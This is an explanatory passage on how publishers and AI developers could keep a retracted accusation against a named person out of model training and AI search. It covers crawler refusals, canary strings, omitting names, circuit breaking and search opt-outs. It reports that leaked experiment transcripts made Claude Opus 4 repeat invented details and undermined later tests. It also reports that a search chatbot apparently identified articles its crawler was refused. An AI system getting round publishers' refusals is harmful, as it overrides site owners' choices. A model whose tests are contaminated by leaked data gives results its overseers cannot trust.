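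A site's refusal of AI crawlers normally affects only future crawls, but developers can choose to apply it to text they already have. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers filtered existing collections to remove material from sites that had since refused popular AI crawlers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found that obeying such refusals reduced performance only slightly in models that a university could afford to train. If other developers also applied refusals to their existing data, a newspaper could withdraw an old story from future training, though this would not change models already trained on it.

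### Marking the text or leaving out the name

Anthropic published 150,000 transcripts from an experiment that later ended up in the pretraining data of its own model, Claude Opus 4. The model repeated the invented details about Jones Foods mostly when a prompt used the experiment's unusual tags or asked about animal welfare. To correct this, Anthropic trained the model to answer prompts from the experiment like Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that the transcripts had not affected. Smaller experiments suggested that the transcripts had not changed the model's behaviour more broadly, but Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to the original experiment.

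This remedy required an earlier model that answered well. In Quellmarsh's case, the model that predates the coverage made up the accusation, so its developer would have to produce the correct answers some other way.

Anthropic also started adding canary strings to the transcripts it publishes. A canary string is a long random code that appears nowhere else, so a developer can search for it and drop every document that contains it. A newspaper could put one in its story about Quellmarsh. But developers would have to look for it, and a reader who copies three paragraphs into a forum, or a journalist who retells the story in new words, would probably leave it out. The method works much better for data that people reuse whole than for news. It also removes the entire article, so it can't separate the accusation from the denial.

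Leaving out the name works even when developers ignore every signal. A report about "a local accountant" doesn't connect her name with the accusation, so a model can't learn that connection from it, however often people repost it. But people who search for Quellmarsh won't find the denial, and readers can't check the story. The protection also ends once any site names her, and a repost without the denial could then be the only page that connects her with the story. A compromise would be to name her only in the body of the article, beside the denial. People who share only the headline then wouldn't spread her name or an accusation against her.

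### Why filtering does not stop retrieval

A filter changes what a model can recall, but a search-connected chatbot can still read the accusation on a web page while it answers. O'Brien and colleagues asked filtered models 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Similarly, no training filter could have kept Bing from using Turley's column.

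O'Brien and colleagues did stop their models from using such passages, through circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. The models then failed even when the prompt contained the answer. A developer who applied circuit breaking to Quellmarsh's name would keep the model from using her denial as well as the accusation, much as a name block does.

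Publishers have to opt out of AI search separately from training. OpenAI states that its search results can take about 24 hours to reflect a change to a site's robots.txt file, so a newspaper can withdraw a story from ChatGPT's search much faster than from anyone's training data. Leaving Google's AI summaries used to be harder. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers leave the summaries without losing their place in ordinary search results, and that Google planned to offer the choice worldwide. *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that site owners would do this through a setting in Search Console, Google's tool for managing how a site appears in search.

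Some chatbots seem to get around such refusals. In February 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research institute, gave eight search chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles that its crawler had no permission to read. It might have found the same text elsewhere, so this doesn't prove that it ignored the refusals. Publishers can enforce a refusal at the network level, but this protects only their own sites. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* describes a Cloudflare service that blocks crawlers which disobey robots.txt.

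USA Today, which published Turley's denial in 2023, was blocking ChatGPT's crawler when the Tow Center ran its tests. ChatGPT still cited one of the paper's articles, using a copy on Yahoo News, an authorised partner that presumably kept the text intact. If the newspaper that cleared Quellmarsh blocked every search crawler, a chatbot asked about her would have to rely on copies elsewhere, and some of those would leave out the denial.
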